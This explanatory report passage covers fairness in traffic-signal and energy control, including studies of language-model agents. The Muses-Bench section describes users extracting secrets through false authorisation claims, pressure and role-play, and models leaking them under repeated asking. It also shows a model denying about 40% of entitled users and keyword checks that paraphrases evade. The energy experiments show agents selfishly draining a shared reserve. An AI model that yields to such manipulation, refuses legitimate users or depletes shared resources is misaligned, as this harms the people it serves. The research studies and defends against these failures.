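The same project used live dispatch data to give emergency vehicles green lights in advance. Their average speed rose from 17 to 25 miles an hour. The share that arrived on green rose from 59% to 76%, or to 67% if measured in the same month a year later. The city's web page gives this improvement as 129%, apparently because 76% is 129% of 59%. SDOT had also planned to measure the delay to side streets and whether it cleared within 15 minutes, but couldn't because of faulty controllers and gaps in the data.

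### Green Light and the old timings

Google's Green Light advises engineers instead of controlling signals. It infers how each light works from the movements of phones running Google Maps, then suggests changes such as moving a few seconds of red from one road to another. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* reports that Green Light operates in 18 cities, including at 114 intersections in Boston, and that early numbers show "the potential" to cut stops by up to 30% and emissions at intersections by up to 10%. These "up to" figures describe the best cases and are of little use for estimating the effect at a typical intersection.

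Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reported that Google had based these results on 70 intersections, most of which didn't have adaptive signals. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, had built a similar tool and tested it in Birmingham, Michigan, where it cut time at intersections by as much as 20% and stops by as much as 30%. Liu put little weight on either number. The town's lights ran on fixed timings based on old traffic counts, and he said of such results, "It's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to."

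The 100-second signal from the earlier example, with four cars in five on the busy road, shows how large this effect can be. The best split gives an average wait of 8 seconds. Software that finds it can report a 36% improvement if the old timing divided the cycle equally, which gave an average wait of 12.5 seconds. The improvement is less than 2% if an engineer had already set the split to 75 and 25 seconds, which gave an average wait of about 8.1 seconds.

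Google also chose its test sites to avoid bus lanes, bike lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means they come from places where few people other than drivers could lose out. Cities with other priorities found some of the advice less useful. Seattle reversed one change because it brought no net benefit. Engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored the suggestions because the software only tries to reduce stops, while they had deliberately set lights to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential streets.

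### Beijing in 2026

Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (June 2026) describes a system at 19 intersections in Haidian district. A large AI model analyses traffic flow and queues, and the system can produce about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. It can also lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. The newspaper reports that average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 intersections around Sidaokou. It contrasts the system with traditional lights that keep the same timing all day. If the gains were measured against those lights, Liu's warning applies in full.

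In August, Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) covered 62 intersections in Chaoyang district where five software agents diagnose problems, write new timings, put them into effect, coordinate and evaluate. Delay at the main intersections fell by more than 15% on average and by up to 30%. Outside rush hour, drivers making a round trip along Chaoyang Road now stop 7 or 8 times at its 58 signals, down from 18 or 19. The newspaper attributes the district's figures to "monitoring" but doesn't say who did it or which dates were compared. Its only named source for how the system works is Qianfang Technology, which installed it.

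A Haidian official told the newspaper that the cameras there track pedestrians as well as vehicles. The system at Sidaokou should therefore have the data that Pittsburgh and Seattle lacked, but the published results cover only cars.

### Four ways to score the same delays

Even with perfect measurements, a city would have to decide what counts as a fair result. Riehl and colleagues, in their paper on fairness in signal control, use four measures, each from a different school of thought:

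- Egalitarian: how equal the delays are, measured by the Gini coefficient.
- Rawlsian: the longest delay that anybody suffers.
- Utilitarian: the total travel time of all vehicles.
- Harsanyian: the average delay, which is what someone with an equal chance of being any driver would expect.

Suppose one signal timing makes four drivers wait 20 seconds each, and another makes three of them wait 10 seconds and the fourth wait 40. All four spend the same time driving.

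| Measure | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 10, 10, 10, 40 | Better timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.32 | Equal waits |
| Longest delay | 20 s | 40 s | Equal waits |
| Total delay | 80 s | 70 s | Unequal waits |
| Average delay | 20 s | 17.5 s | Unequal waits |

The Gini coefficient is the average difference in delay across all pairs of drivers, including each driver paired with themselves, divided by twice the average delay. For the second timing, that is 11.25 ÷ 35, or 0.32. The coefficient's weakness is that a signal that made everyone wait five minutes would get a perfect score of 0.

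Total and average delay rank two signals the same way when the same number of vehicles gets through under each. The rankings can differ when one signal lets fewer vehicles finish, because the total excludes the delay of people still stuck outside the area.

### Esslingen: fairness among drivers

Riehl and colleagues applied all four measures to a simulation of Schorndorfer Strasse in Esslingen, Germany, a main road with five signalised junctions. They used real traffic data from an afternoon rush in March 2024 and ran each controller 20 times. Their baseline was the core that SCOOT and SCATS share.

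They tested two additions. The first is the waiting penalty described earlier, which limits the busier road's extra green when waiting builds up on the other roads. The second is an early switch. When a vehicle reaches a red light and would wait longer than a set time, the controller ends the other road's green a few seconds early and gives those seconds to the waiting vehicle's road. It returns those seconds in the next cycle, and it can't switch early at the same junction two cycles in a row.

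| Controller | Gini | Longest delay | Total travel time | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS core | 0.509 | 878 s | 326 h | 127 s |
| With waiting penalty | 0.499 | 852 s | 314 h | 114 s |
| With early switch | 0.496 | 808 s | 331 h | 129 s |
| Max-pressure | 0.577 | 1,247 s | 329 h | 145 s |
| Fixed cycle | 0.641 | 2,677 s | 411 h | 325 s |

The fixed cycle did worst on all four measures, and its most delayed driver lost almost 45 minutes. Moving from fixed to adaptive timing therefore made traffic both faster and fairer among drivers. Max-pressure came fairly close to the SCOOT/SCATS core on total travel time, but it let 14% fewer vehicles through.

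The waiting penalty improved every measure and raised throughput by 2.8%, but the gains in equality were tiny. The longest delay fell by 26 seconds, though it typically varied by about 320 seconds between runs. The change was supposed to help side-road drivers, but their median delay fell by 9 seconds while that of main-road drivers fell by 17, so the gap between the two groups grew from 22 seconds to 31.

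The same paper's breakdown of delays by where drivers started conflicts with these results. There, the waiting penalty raised average delay from 135 seconds to 143 for main-road drivers and from 141 to 144 for side-road drivers. The overall average can't fall by 13 seconds while delays in both groups rise by these amounts. The early switch also looks far worse in the breakdown, with the longest delay rising from about 660 seconds to more than 1,000. Delays became slightly more equal in both sets of results, and the throughput figures don't depend on the conflicting averages. But the claim that fairness improved without a loss of efficiency needs a rerun, which should be possible because the team has published its code.

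The team modelled no one on foot, so their comparison can show only how drivers share delay with other drivers.

### Melbourne: drivers against people on foot

In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) simulated three busy junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne and trained a reinforcement-learning controller to reduce the number of people delayed at each moment. The count gives equal weight to everyone waiting to cross on foot and everyone in a vehicle moving slower than 5 kilometres an hour, including bus passengers. The controller chooses a shared length of 30 to 70 seconds for the next two signal phases and decides at each junction how to split that time between them.

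The controller had the lowest delay per person of the ten tested in all seven traffic scenarios. The next-best controller from outside its family was 10% to 20% behind in most scenarios, but under 3% behind when traffic was near the road's capacity, because timing matters less once the lanes are full.

But people on foot did better under some of the rivals. The table compares it with CMRM, a learning controller that other researchers developed.

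| Scenario | Per vehicle, human-centric | Per pedestrian, human-centric | Per vehicle, CMRM | Per pedestrian, CMRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | 98 s | 77 s | 156 s | 46 s |
| Rush hour | 134 s | 72 s | 238 s | 57 s |
| Near capacity | 192 s | 63 s | 253 s | 44 s |

In rush hour, CMRM saved each pedestrian 15 seconds but delayed each vehicle by 105 seconds, which is a poor trade. Near capacity, a controller called MAA2C made a better one, cutting pedestrians' wait to 42 seconds while delaying each vehicle only 26 seconds more than the human-centric controller did.

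Zhang and colleagues attribute pedestrians' longer waits to the much larger number of people in vehicles. This follows from the objective, because a controller that counts everyone equally and minimises the total wait will favour the larger group, even if it is called equitable. Riehl and colleagues would class it as utilitarian. Zhang and colleagues report neither the longest wait nor how equal the waits were, so two of the four measures are missing.

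Delays for bus passengers are also hard to find in the results. The controller counts these passengers, but the published delays are averages per vehicle, so a full bus is weighted the same as a car with one person in it.

Small technical choices also had a large effect on pedestrians. The team varied two training settings, one at a time, in the off-peak scenario. Changing the discount on later rewards moved the average pedestrian wait between 77 and 120 seconds, and changing the size of each learning step moved it between 49 and 85. Vehicle delay stayed between 93 and 113 seconds. The step size with the lowest total delay left pedestrians waiting 79 seconds, while another cut their wait to 49 seconds with a total delay 8% higher. An engineer who looked only at total delay would have picked the first and missed the longer wait for pedestrians.

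The fixed-time signals in the comparison look unrealistically bad. Average pedestrian waits ranged from over three minutes to ten minutes, although a signal that repeats a normal cycle should let people cross within one or two minutes. The long waits probably reflect how the simulation set up the fixed plans, which are a weak baseline of the kind Liu warned about. The comparisons between learning controllers are more informative.

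### What fairness cost

Making signals fairer took little from other road users where the existing timing was inefficient. Mercer Street's drivers lost nothing measurable when people walking alongside them got a longer signal, because the drivers' light was already green during that time. In Esslingen, accounting for waiting time seems to have helped the controller divide green time better for everyone, if the favourable set of results is right.

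Shortening pedestrians' waits delayed vehicles more where both groups needed the same signal time. In Melbourne, the controllers that served pedestrians best always made vehicles wait longer, by 26 seconds to more than 100. The effect on real streets is unknown, since no city has published how much time drivers lose when people crossing a main road wait less.

Besides leaving out pedestrian delay, the field tests don't report the longest wait anyone had, which a Rawlsian would ask for first, or whether the same people lost out every day. The tests also lasted only between a few days and a few months, and Aleksandar Stevanovic, an engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told Scientific American that making driving easier tends to bring more of it. If that happens, drivers' gains shrink over the years and people waiting to cross have more cars to wait for.

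Pedestrian delay is probably the easiest of these gaps to close. Where people press a button, the signal can record when they pressed it and when the walk sign came on. According to Ostrow, SDOT said after the 2017 walking tour that it was willing to include a measure of pedestrian service in future evaluations. SDOT's 2025 evaluation lists pedestrian delay as "Not able to measure".

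## How language-model agents handle private requests against a public goal

The signals in Seattle and Esslingen respond to numbers, so a driver cannot get a longer green light by asking for one. An infrastructure agent built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could read a message about a passenger in labour, look up the route to the nearest hospital and explain its decision afterwards. But anyone able to send it a message could also try to persuade it. The model would also receive its public goal as text, alongside the requests that compete with that goal.

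Current models have had little preparation for weighing private requests against a public goal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers mostly train them on conversations in which a single user gives the instructions. None of the systems they tested had separate slots for several users, so all the messages had to go into one user's turn with a name in front of each, and the model had to work out from the text who could overrule whom.

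### Weights and hard rules

Yang and colleagues describe the task as a choice between actions. Each person the agent should serve is a *principal*, who has a utility (a measure of how well an outcome suits that person) and a weight that somebody outside the agent sets:

value of an action = sum over all principals of (weight × utility)

The agent should pick the highest-value action that the rules allow. A precedence rule forbids granting a person's request over a conflicting one from someone of higher rank. An access rule forbids revealing private information to anyone without permission to see it. Both are hard constraints, so the agent rules out actions that break them before comparing the rest.

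In the running example, the bus gets the green if everyone has a weight of 1, and the turning driver gets it if people's bids set the weights. If a rule puts ambulances first and one is waiting, only one action is allowed, whatever the weights.

Most of the disagreement over who should go first is about which weights and rules to use. Yang and colleagues tested only cases in which the rules already determine the answer, so their results measure whether a model follows a policy, not whether it can balance competing interests well without one.

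### Twenty-six models in an office

The tests, called Muses-Bench, take place in simulated offices. In the first, employees with different levels of authority send conflicting instructions. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The model lists the instructions it accepts and then carries them out. The score for choosing penalises both kinds of mistake:

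score = 2 × correctly accepted ÷ (accepted + should have accepted)

A model that should accept three requests, and accepts those three plus one more, scores 6 ÷ 7, or 86%.

In the second test, the model guards confidential information, such as salaries, that only some users may see. Other users try to get it by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. In the third test, the model arranges a meeting between people who may not say when they are free unless asked. The table shows the four models with the highest average scores out of 100, and the one with the lowest.

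| Model | Right requests chosen | Instructions carried out | Secrets kept | Authorised users served | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

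The best models are good at telling whose instructions count, but less good at refusing only the people they should. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret, but it shared secrets with only about 60% of the users entitled to them. A traffic-signal agent with the same record would deny priority to nearly every fake ambulance, but also to about four in ten real ones.

The models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 on this measure when users' requests were compatible and 86.8 when they conflicted. People without permission were also more likely to obtain secrets if they kept asking. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. A user agent at a junction could send ten messages in a few seconds.

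Even a failed attempt can harm other people. When Yang and colleagues reran the second test with the other users removed, GPT-5.2 served over 99% of authorised users, compared with 60% when everyone was present. The presence of legitimate users also helped protect secrets. GPT-5.2 gave them away in 32% of conversations when only an attacker was present, and in none when legitimate users were there too.

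Stating the rules more clearly did not reliably help. The team gave four models a verified list of who held which rank and a procedure for settling conflicts. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose by 7 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 6, and the changes in the other two could be due to chance. In another variation, people with junior job titles had the highest authority, and the instructions explained that titles didn't matter. Three of the models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 7 points. A signal agent that made the same mistake might favour a message from a "chief surgeon" over one from someone with a plainer title whom the city ranks higher.

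These are tests of office work with simulated users, and the models in those two variations are older than the ones at the top of the table. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes. But an average score overstates the reliability of any agent that people are trying to manipulate, because they will look for the cases in which it fails.

### Enforcing the rules in ordinary code

In *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026), a module called the Gatekeeper looks up each user's rank and permissions in the operator's records before the language model runs. The Gatekeeper is ordinary code, so nothing a user writes can change the result. A Mediator then uses a language model to draft a plan for each user with those ranks fixed.

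Separate copies of the model, called Workers, each answer one user and see only that user's messages, so one person's arguments never enter another's conversation. The ComplianceChecker, which is ordinary code, then searches every answer for secrets the user isn't allowed to see and replaces any answer that contains one with a standard refusal.

Fan and colleagues compared Harness-MU with a single model that handles all users at once, testing four models on two of the Muses-Bench tests. With Harness-MU, no unauthorised user obtained a secret. DeepSeek V4 Pro served 99% of authorised users, up from 60%. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano served 59%, up from 26%. When instructions conflicted, accuracy rose from 87% to 97% for DeepSeek and from 31% to 78% for GPT-4.1 nano.

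The perfect secrecy score is limited evidence that the agents keep secrets. The test counts a leak when an answer contains an item from a list of sensitive words and figures, and the ComplianceChecker searches for items on the same list, so a paraphrase that avoided every listed item would pass both. The accuracy gains are better evidence because most of them came before the checker was applied, including GPT-4.1 nano's rise to 72% on conflicting instructions.

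This kind of checking should work better for a traffic signal than for an office assistant, whose answer can be any text. A signal agent's action is just a phase and a number of seconds, so ordinary code can check all of it against the minimum crossing time, the maximum red and the order of priority. The code can't detect whether a persuasive message influenced the choice between two phases that the rules both allow. An operator could avoid that by having code make this choice too, and using the model only to turn messages into facts that someone can verify. The Gatekeeper also relies on the operator's records being correct, so it wouldn't protect against a stolen ambulance key or the invented cars described earlier.

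Harness-MU also assumes that one organisation runs the whole system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, contrasts this with systems in which several organisations' agents work under agreed rules, and with open environments that have no common authority. A city that accepted requests from wallet agents and navigation apps could check each request on arrival, but it couldn't control how the companies' agents behave.

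### Four agents and one energy reserve

Several experiments have studied this behaviour by giving a group of agents a shared resource and nobody to manage it. This work began with GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies, which examined how groups form norms and what happens when some members have more power than others. Those studies also found that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce more cooperation.

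Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment puts four copies of one model in charge of four sites that produce and use electricity. Each site has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. After using its own battery, each site is 2.75 kWh short, so the group is 11 kWh short. An agent can cut some of its site's use or draw on a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh. The public grid supplies whatever the reserve can't.

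The reserve refills like a fish stock, slowly when it is nearly empty or nearly full:

replenishment = r × level × (1 − level ÷ capacity)

It refills fastest at half capacity, where it gains r × capacity ÷ 4 each round. With r at 0.611, that is 9.17 kWh, less than the 11 kWh the group would like to take. The researchers varied only r.

Each agent was instructed to keep its own site supplied for as long as the run lasted. It was warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but was never asked to preserve that capacity. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that a run would end after 24 rounds. Each entry in the table shows how far the reserve was below the level at which it refills fastest, averaged over ten runs.

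| Fastest possible refill per round | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents caused no trouble until there wasn't enough power for everyone. In the scarcest condition, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. Under the formula for refilling it, an empty reserve can't recover unless the agents put power back.

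Demand exceeded the fastest refill by 1.83 kWh a night, so to save the reserve each site needed to cut just under half a kWh, or about 5% of its use. Over 24 rounds, the shortfall adds up to about 44 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count a kWh of cuts as half as bad as a kWh bought from the grid, so saving the reserve would have been as bad as buying 22 kWh. The agents' purchases averaged between 17 and 40 kWh, depending on the model, not counting any cuts they made. Within the run, draining the reserve was therefore not clearly worse for every group than saving it, though the larger loss would have come later.

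The researchers also calculated that purely selfish players would preserve the reserve in every condition if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models therefore acted like impatient selfish players, though the experiment can't show whether the cause was poor planning or something else. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% in the scarcest condition but made no clear difference to the other two models.

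The experiment is good evidence that user agents with private goals need something to mediate their access to a scarce resource. It can't show whether a model would abandon a public goal, because nobody gave these agents one.

### Worse than tossing a coin

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide independently, in each round, whether to ask for one unit of a resource that could supply only one or two. If too many asked, the system overloaded. They ran the experiment 43 times, for 30 to 100 rounds each, with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

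In Mori and Johnson's baseline, each agent decides at random whether to ask, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. With four agents and two units, that probability is one half, and three or more agents ask, overloading the system, in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, or 31% of rounds. Small language models overloaded the system in 54% of rounds and large ones in 73%. Mori and Johnson suspect that similar models reason alike from the same history and so tend to act alike. They caution that the runs with large and small models differed in other ways too.

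The payoffs explain part of the result. An agent won a point if it asked and there was room, or if it stayed out and the system overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. If the other three agents each decide by coin toss, asking wins half the time and staying out wins one time in eight. If all four ask with the same probability and none can gain by changing it, each asks in about 65% of rounds, and the system overloads in about 57%. The small models did roughly what selfish players would do, and the large models did worse than that.

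One sentence in the instructions could matter more than the choice of model. When three large models competed for one unit, overload occurred in 25% of rounds if the instructions described all three as cautious, close to the baseline for that case, and in 89% if the instructions described them as optimists. However, caution could also leave agents without supply. About a quarter of all the agents rarely asked for it, and their longest stretch without any averaged more than 70 rounds.

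An infrastructure agent that received the requests before anyone acted on them could remove the guesswork by granting two and refusing the rest, but it would still face the usual problem of choosing which two.

### Bargaining over batteries

Agents can also settle a conflict by talking to each other. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) set up two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a say over the same diesel generators and batteries on a simulated local grid. One aimed to keep costs low. Grid power was expensive at the hour in question, so it proposed running the diesels and discharging the batteries. The other aimed to keep reserves for an emergency, so it proposed saving the fuel and charging the batteries.

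The researchers compared three ways for the agents to reach a decision: direct negotiation, mediation by a third model, and a fixed formula that combined their proposals. They ran 20 trials of each, all on the same hour of invented data. In the table, 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 is the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserves agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
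| Negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Negotiation gave both agents their best results relative to the fixed procedure, and its outcomes generally could not be improved for one side without hurting the other, but it also varied most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues found the more structured methods more consistent and fairer, although mediation left the widest gap between the two sides on average. Consistency matters to a public operator, which would struggle to explain why two identical evenings ended with different amounts of power in reserve.

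The fixed procedure gives more weight to an agent that has moved towards the middle:

weight = distance of its opening proposal from the latest average ÷ distance of its current proposal from that average

An agent can gain by exaggerating its request when both agents move towards the average of their proposals. If one agent wants a battery to discharge 10 kilowatts and the other wants it to charge at 10, the average is zero and stays there when both move halfway towards it. If the first agent opens with 20 instead, the average is 5 and stays there, so the exaggeration gains it 5 kilowatts. In the experiment, a separate program calculated the opening proposals within the equipment's limits, so the agents had little opportunity to exaggerate.

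The procedure could also end without agreement. In one trial, the reserves agent conceded less and less, and after ten rounds the program imposed its latest average. Agents in a real system would soon learn to plan for an imposed average.

### Radios with a shared score

An earlier test with radios changed what each agent stood to gain. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge from 2016 to 2019. Teams built radio networks that chose their own frequencies and had to share a band with rival networks. The software combined hand-written rules with machine learning and did not use language models.

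In outline, DARPA let a team keep the points its own network earned only if every network in the match reached a minimum level of service. If any network fell short, every team received the lowest network's score. Suppose the minimum is 50 and three networks earn 80, 60 and 30, so every team gets 30. If the strongest network gives up some of its frequencies, so that it drops to 65 and the weakest rises to 50, its team's score goes up from 30 to 65.

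Below the minimum, this is the maximin rule introduced earlier. Above it, teams could compete freely. That gave software built to pursue its own team's interests an incentive to help neighbouring networks, which the agents in the energy experiment lacked. But the contest took place in a large radio emulator, where a referee could measure every network's service and teams cared only about their scores. A city can't rely on the same incentive with a taxi company, because the company's profits don't depend on how long other people wait.

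### How much authority reviewers would allow

All the experiments above ran in simulation or emulation, as did most other work on language-model agents in transport. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 systems released by early August 2026. Only one, which drove a car, had been through a controlled real-world test.

Four of the 42 dealt with signals or public transport. Two chose signal phases in a traffic simulator and used the results to guide later choices. The other two worked offline. One gave advice about conflicts and priority at junctions, and the other answered questions about public transport timetables. The reviewers could not clearly separate the language model's contribution from the effect of the rest of the system in any of the four.

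Sabir and colleagues would let language models interpret incidents, explain decisions, suggest strategies and set up other controllers. Verified controllers and accountable operators would handle signal timing, the rules on which movements may run together and the fallback when something fails. A separate monitor, outside the model, should be able to reject any action and record what happened. One system in the review, Virtual Traffic Police, already divides the work this way in simulation. Its language model adjusts the settings of conventional controllers after an unexpected incident, and those controllers keep running the lights.

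Their main reason is that nobody has shown how these systems fail. None of the 42 came with substantial evidence on robustness. Speed is another concern, because signal control requires a decision every few seconds, a late answer is useless, and a language model's response time is hard to guarantee. The timetable system took 17 to 19 seconds to answer a question when it could retry after errors, almost as long as the whole green in the running example. Newer models may be faster, and choosing a signal phase is a simpler task.

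In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) found the same gaps in power systems, robotics, computing centres and communication networks. Agents lack safety guarantees for unfamiliar conditions, researchers have no standard tests of whether an operator can trust them, and human oversight is inadequate. They recommend graded certification like that used in aviation and carmaking. Until such certification exists, the more cautious proposals for grids have language models assist control-room staff, who supervise them.

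A bad decision on the grid can damage equipment or black out a district. With the cabinet hardware and the limit on red time described earlier, a bad decision by a signal agent would usually only delay people. Signals are therefore the more sensible place to try giving language models some authority, provided that ordinary code keeps those limits in force.

The agents in Beijing's Chaoyang district already have more authority than the reviewers recommend, because they implement their own signal timings. The published results don't show how the agents would handle a request that helped one driver and delayed everyone else.

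## Who sets the objective and who answers for it

Every way of sharing out green time depends on settings that somebody has to choose. A controller that minimises delay needs a weight for each kind of traveller, an auction needs a reserve price, a credit scheme needs an allowance, and a public ranking needs an order. Often the supplier chooses many of these settings and a city engineer approves the resulting timings.

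### Settings that look technical

Some choices that affect people look purely technical. In Riehl and colleagues' reconstruction, the core of the traffic-signal systems SCOOT and SCATS is designed to keep the busiest lane's degree of saturation near 0.9. Suppose two equally busy roads cross, their combined traffic needs 72% of the total time, and changing phases wastes 10 seconds per cycle. A target of 0.9 then requires a 50-second cycle, because 40 seconds of green used at 90% comes to 36 seconds, which is 72% of 50.

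An engineer who wants more slack might lower the target to 0.8. The cycle must then be 100 seconds long, with 90 seconds of green used at 80% of capacity. A pedestrian who just misses the walk signal waits almost 50 seconds longer, though the engineer may only have meant to stop queues from spilling over.

Outsiders can't easily trace such effects because the owners of SCOOT and SCATS keep the systems' exact workings secret. Private ownership can't fully explain this secrecy, since SCATS belongs to New South Wales's transport agency. A city that licenses either system can still set limits such as the maximum green time, and could publish those limits and the resulting waits without revealing any code.

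### Free advice from Google

Google's Green Light leaves cities formally in charge. Vancouver joined in July 2026, on terms described in *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (Daily Hive, 2026). Google suggests changes to signal timing, and the city decides whether to make them. Google cannot connect to the signals or get a copy of the city's timing plans, and the city cannot access Google's Maps data or software. The pilot is free for Vancouver and runs until the end of 2027, but the city can end it earlier with 60 days' notice.

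Google decided what its traffic-signal software looks for, which is mainly fewer stops and less idling. Suppose one change would save drivers 100 person-seconds a cycle and another would save pedestrians 300. Software that searches for fewer stops will suggest the first, and the engineers may never hear of the second. They can reject a bad suggestion, but that doesn't give them a better one. Google also measures the results by stops and traffic flow.

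Vancouver made the agreement without a tender because Green Light depends on Google's own data and closed software. That is a reasonable ground, but a city normally uses a tender to write down what it wants a system to do. A city near Edmonton was more careful with another supplier, NoTraffic. According to Daily Hive's *Changes may be coming to some traffic lights*, the city's council agreed to consider the company's AI timing for two corridors and asked staff to report on trying rival systems elsewhere.

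Boston has an outside evaluator, the traffic analytics company INRIX. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that average delay fell 13.5% and unnecessary stops fell 20% at newly retimed intersections. The city's own Traffic Management Center makes the changes, so a city employee answers for each one. The independent evaluation is an improvement, though the published results still cover only traffic. The announcement does not address who owns the data.

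### The trial in Moreton Bay

WhichCar reports that Moreton Bay's council, north of Brisbane, is about to install an AI-controlled traffic signal at one intersection in Petrie, using equipment from the Austrian company SWARCO. Most Australian signals control traffic movements in fixed groups, but the new hardware controls each movement separately. It can also favour particular kinds of road user, such as buses or cyclists, so somebody has to decide which ones it should favour.

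The City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) sets no order of priority among them. The council talked mostly about motorists waiting at red lights, and the mayor, Peter Flannery, said the system could give priority to "higher traffic flows of vehicles including public transport". Favouring the largest flow is close to counting vehicles, which in the running example gives the main road the green light.

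In an article asking whose time matters most, Mirjalili, a professor of artificial intelligence, urged councils to decide on their goals before turning to the technology. A council might put safety first near a school, buses first on a busy route, and pedestrians first in a shopping street. Councils should then explain those choices and say who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Moreton Bay still has time to do this, since the trial starts with one site. But the council hopes to build a city-wide business case from it, according to iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI*, and a business case can settle priorities without anyone noticing. South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money* puts the cost of making 5,000 motorists wait 20 minutes at more than $33,000, or about $19.80 an hour each.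 At that rate, a 20-second delay costs the eight main-road drivers a total of 88 cents and the 30 bus passengers $3.30. The passengers' delay outweighs the drivers' if the department applies its figure to everyone, but isn't counted if the figure applies only to motorists.

New South Wales began with a different goal at a crossing in Manly, which was to move crowds safely. When a ferry arrives, the number of people on foot there can rise from a dozen to more than a thousand within minutes. The state used thermal cameras and adaptive signals to manage these crowds. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reported 34% fewer people stepping out on the flashing red man.

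Naming someone to answer for a system takes little effort. *Smart traffic monitoring*, a public notice from Redland City Council, also in Queensland, states that the council is accountable for a trial of pedestrian and cycle sensors and that Vivacity Labs supplies them. A notice beside an AI-controlled traffic signal could add what the software is designed to minimise and the longest it may keep anyone waiting.

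### What the EU's AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The company that develops such a system has to manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, document how it works and make it keep logs. It also has to design it so that people can oversee it, and meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. The city or grid operator that uses the system has to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and monitor how it performs.

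None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act is too demanding on high-risk systems and that the delay only gave Brussels more time.

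Some AI traffic signals also may not qualify as safety components, which are components that perform a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that could give conflicting roads a green light at once would clearly qualify, but software that only moves seconds from one phase to another might not if hardware in the signal cabinet blocks conflicting greens.

The Act would in any case do little to settle who goes first. It mainly concerns whether a system is safe and under control, and a signal that reliably makes the same side street wait could be both. The 2024 text also exempts this category of infrastructure from two duties that would have helped. Public bodies don't have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people who lose out from a decision don't get the Act's right to an explanation.

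### Whether a utility may sell priority

Electric utilities in the United States have long been required, in general, to serve everyone in their territory on reasonable terms. The Federal Power Act forbids "undue preference or advantage" in wholesale sales and transmission, and state laws put similar limits on local service. EU law also prohibits grid operators from discriminating between users.

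A ban on *undue* discrimination still lets a utility treat customers differently when their circumstances differ, or when the cost or operation of the grid justifies it. Many utilities already offer lower-priority service. For example, a factory on an interruptible tariff pays less and agrees to lose its power early in a shortage. In 1987 the economists Chao and Wilson proposed going further with *priority service pricing*, in which customers choose a level of reliability from a menu and pay accordingly.

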